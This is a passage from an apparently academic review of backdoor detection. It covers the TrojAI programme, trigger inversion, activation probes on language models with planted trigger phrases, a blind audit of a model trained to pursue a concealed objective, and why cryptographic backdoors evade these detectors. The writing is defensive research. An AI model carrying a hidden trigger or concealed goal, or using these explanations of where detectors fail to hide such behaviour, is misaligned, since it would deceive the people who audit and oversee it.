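*HALO* (2025) concludes from a small example that standard methods for training robust classifiers do not make the detector robust, and that the model also has to train on altered OOD inputs. The example's inputs are points in a plane, with two familiar regions and two unfamiliar ones, placed so that a perfectly robust classifier and detector exist. The conclusion is consistent with Tramèr's theorems, which do not cover altered OOD inputs.

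A successful attack proves that a detector is not robust to changes of that size, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust, because a better attack may still work. The AUC of 0.702 is therefore only an upper limit on how well RODEO's detector withstands an attacker. A certificate like those of GOOD would rule out better attacks. Breaking many detectors, however, does not prove that every possible detector will break.

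### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised search for planted backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began work in 2020. Teams received trained models and built software to identify which ones contained backdoors. The organisers then tested this software on models that the teams could not see. The programme covered image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and cybersecurity software. In a second phase, from 2022, teams also tried to remove the backdoors.

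Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models, but becomes much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computation, but the report calls it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

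Methods that worked on images often failed on text until teams substantially reworked them. The programme also found no way to remove a backdoor with certainty while preserving the model's normal performance.

Researchers have found that honestly trained models can have "natural" trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may use grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this. Finding a trigger therefore does not prove that someone planted it. Likewise, finding a collision in the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues does not prove that the collision was planted.

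According to the report, large language models have so many possible text inputs that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible. A trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> forms, which is too many to try them all. But trigger inversion normally follows signs that one candidate works better than another, so the size of the search space alone does not prove that the search must fail.

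### Probes for an active backdoor

The programme's researchers also tested whether a simple probe can detect when a backdoor is active. They used 40 language models with planted trigger phrases that each produced a fixed response. For every backdoor, they recorded the model's activations on inputs with and without the trigger. They used the difference between the two average activations as the probe's direction, and scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along it.

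The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935, with a median of 0.993. To check that the probes were not just recognising the trigger's last word, the researchers put that word into the harmless inputs too. Probes at the model's input then did no better than guessing, but by about the fourth of 32 layers, probes were close to their best performance.

The results depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the backdoor. The average AUC was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the backdoor response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. The probe uses the model's activations at the end of the trigger, so in the first case it may be detecting that the model is about to give the response.

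An AUC does not determine the error rates at a particular threshold. If the scores for both kinds of input followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.998 would mean missing fewer than 1% of active triggers at a 5% false-alarm rate, and an AUC of 0.865 would mean missing about 53%.

The researchers who trained these probes also had information that a defender may lack. They trained the probes on examples of the trigger and reported the best layer for each backdoor, which they could identify only because they knew when the backdoor was active. The defender in Kaneko's main experiments has similar information. The probe results do not show how an inspector could find the first trigger in a model of unknown origin.

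### Reconstructed triggers and blind audits

Even when a search recovers something like a trigger, people may not recognise it. In a 2024 competition at the SaTML conference, the organisers planted 16 backdoors in one ResNet-50 image classifier, with triggers such as a smiley-face sticker, a jellybean texture or a fork in the picture. Competitors knew 12 of the triggers and had to discover the other four. The organisers showed reconstructions of the triggers to 100 people, who tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. Planted backdoors can also be unreliable. The stickers worked on at least 92% of images, but the everyday objects worked on only 18% to 43%.

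Blind audits more closely resemble an inspection in which the inspector doesn't know what to look for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and gave it to four teams who did not know what the objective was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, did not. This is consistent with access mattering, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The audit also provides no false-alarm rate, because it included no models without a concealed objective.

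### Why planted test cases say little about cryptographic backdoors

Researchers create most planted behaviours by poisoning training data or fine-tuning a model. These methods work on ordinary networks and make it practical to produce many examples. The organisers of TrojAI trained 209 language models for one round alone. They could also vary the trigger, the amount of poisoned data and the training method, and check that each backdoor worked before using the model in a test. Poisoning is also a realistic threat because many developers use public data and models from other suppliers.

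The cryptographic constructions are much harder to use in this way. Those that obfuscate a whole network are too slow to run, and others require a particular kind of network or honest models with unusual weights. A fair test would also need honest models from the same training procedure for comparison.

Success against poisoned models does not carry over to these constructions, because they remove the signs that the detectors look for. Weight analysis depends on statistical differences between altered and honest weights, and white-box undetectable backdoors leave none that an efficient test can use reliably. Trigger inversion needs inputs that bring the model closer to the target response. In the signature backdoor, a nearly correct signature is as useless as a random one, so near misses cannot guide the search. Kaneko's theorem explains part of the difference, since it limits poisoning to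 learnable trigger rules but does not apply to these constructions.

Failure on planted test cases is equally weak evidence of a limit in principle. One TrojAI experiment used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features that are each meant to have a recognisable meaning, to look for a backdoor. The researchers compared a clean language model with one in which the word "playfully" was the trigger. The two models' features differed even on harmless inputs, so the researchers could not link any feature to the backdoor. Reese and colleagues point out that an autoencoder might still be able to learn such a feature, and suggest using more knowledge of the planted behaviour in training it. The simple probes had used that kind of knowledge when they succeeded on other models. A proof that detection is impossible would have to cover every efficient method, including those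 that nobody has tried.
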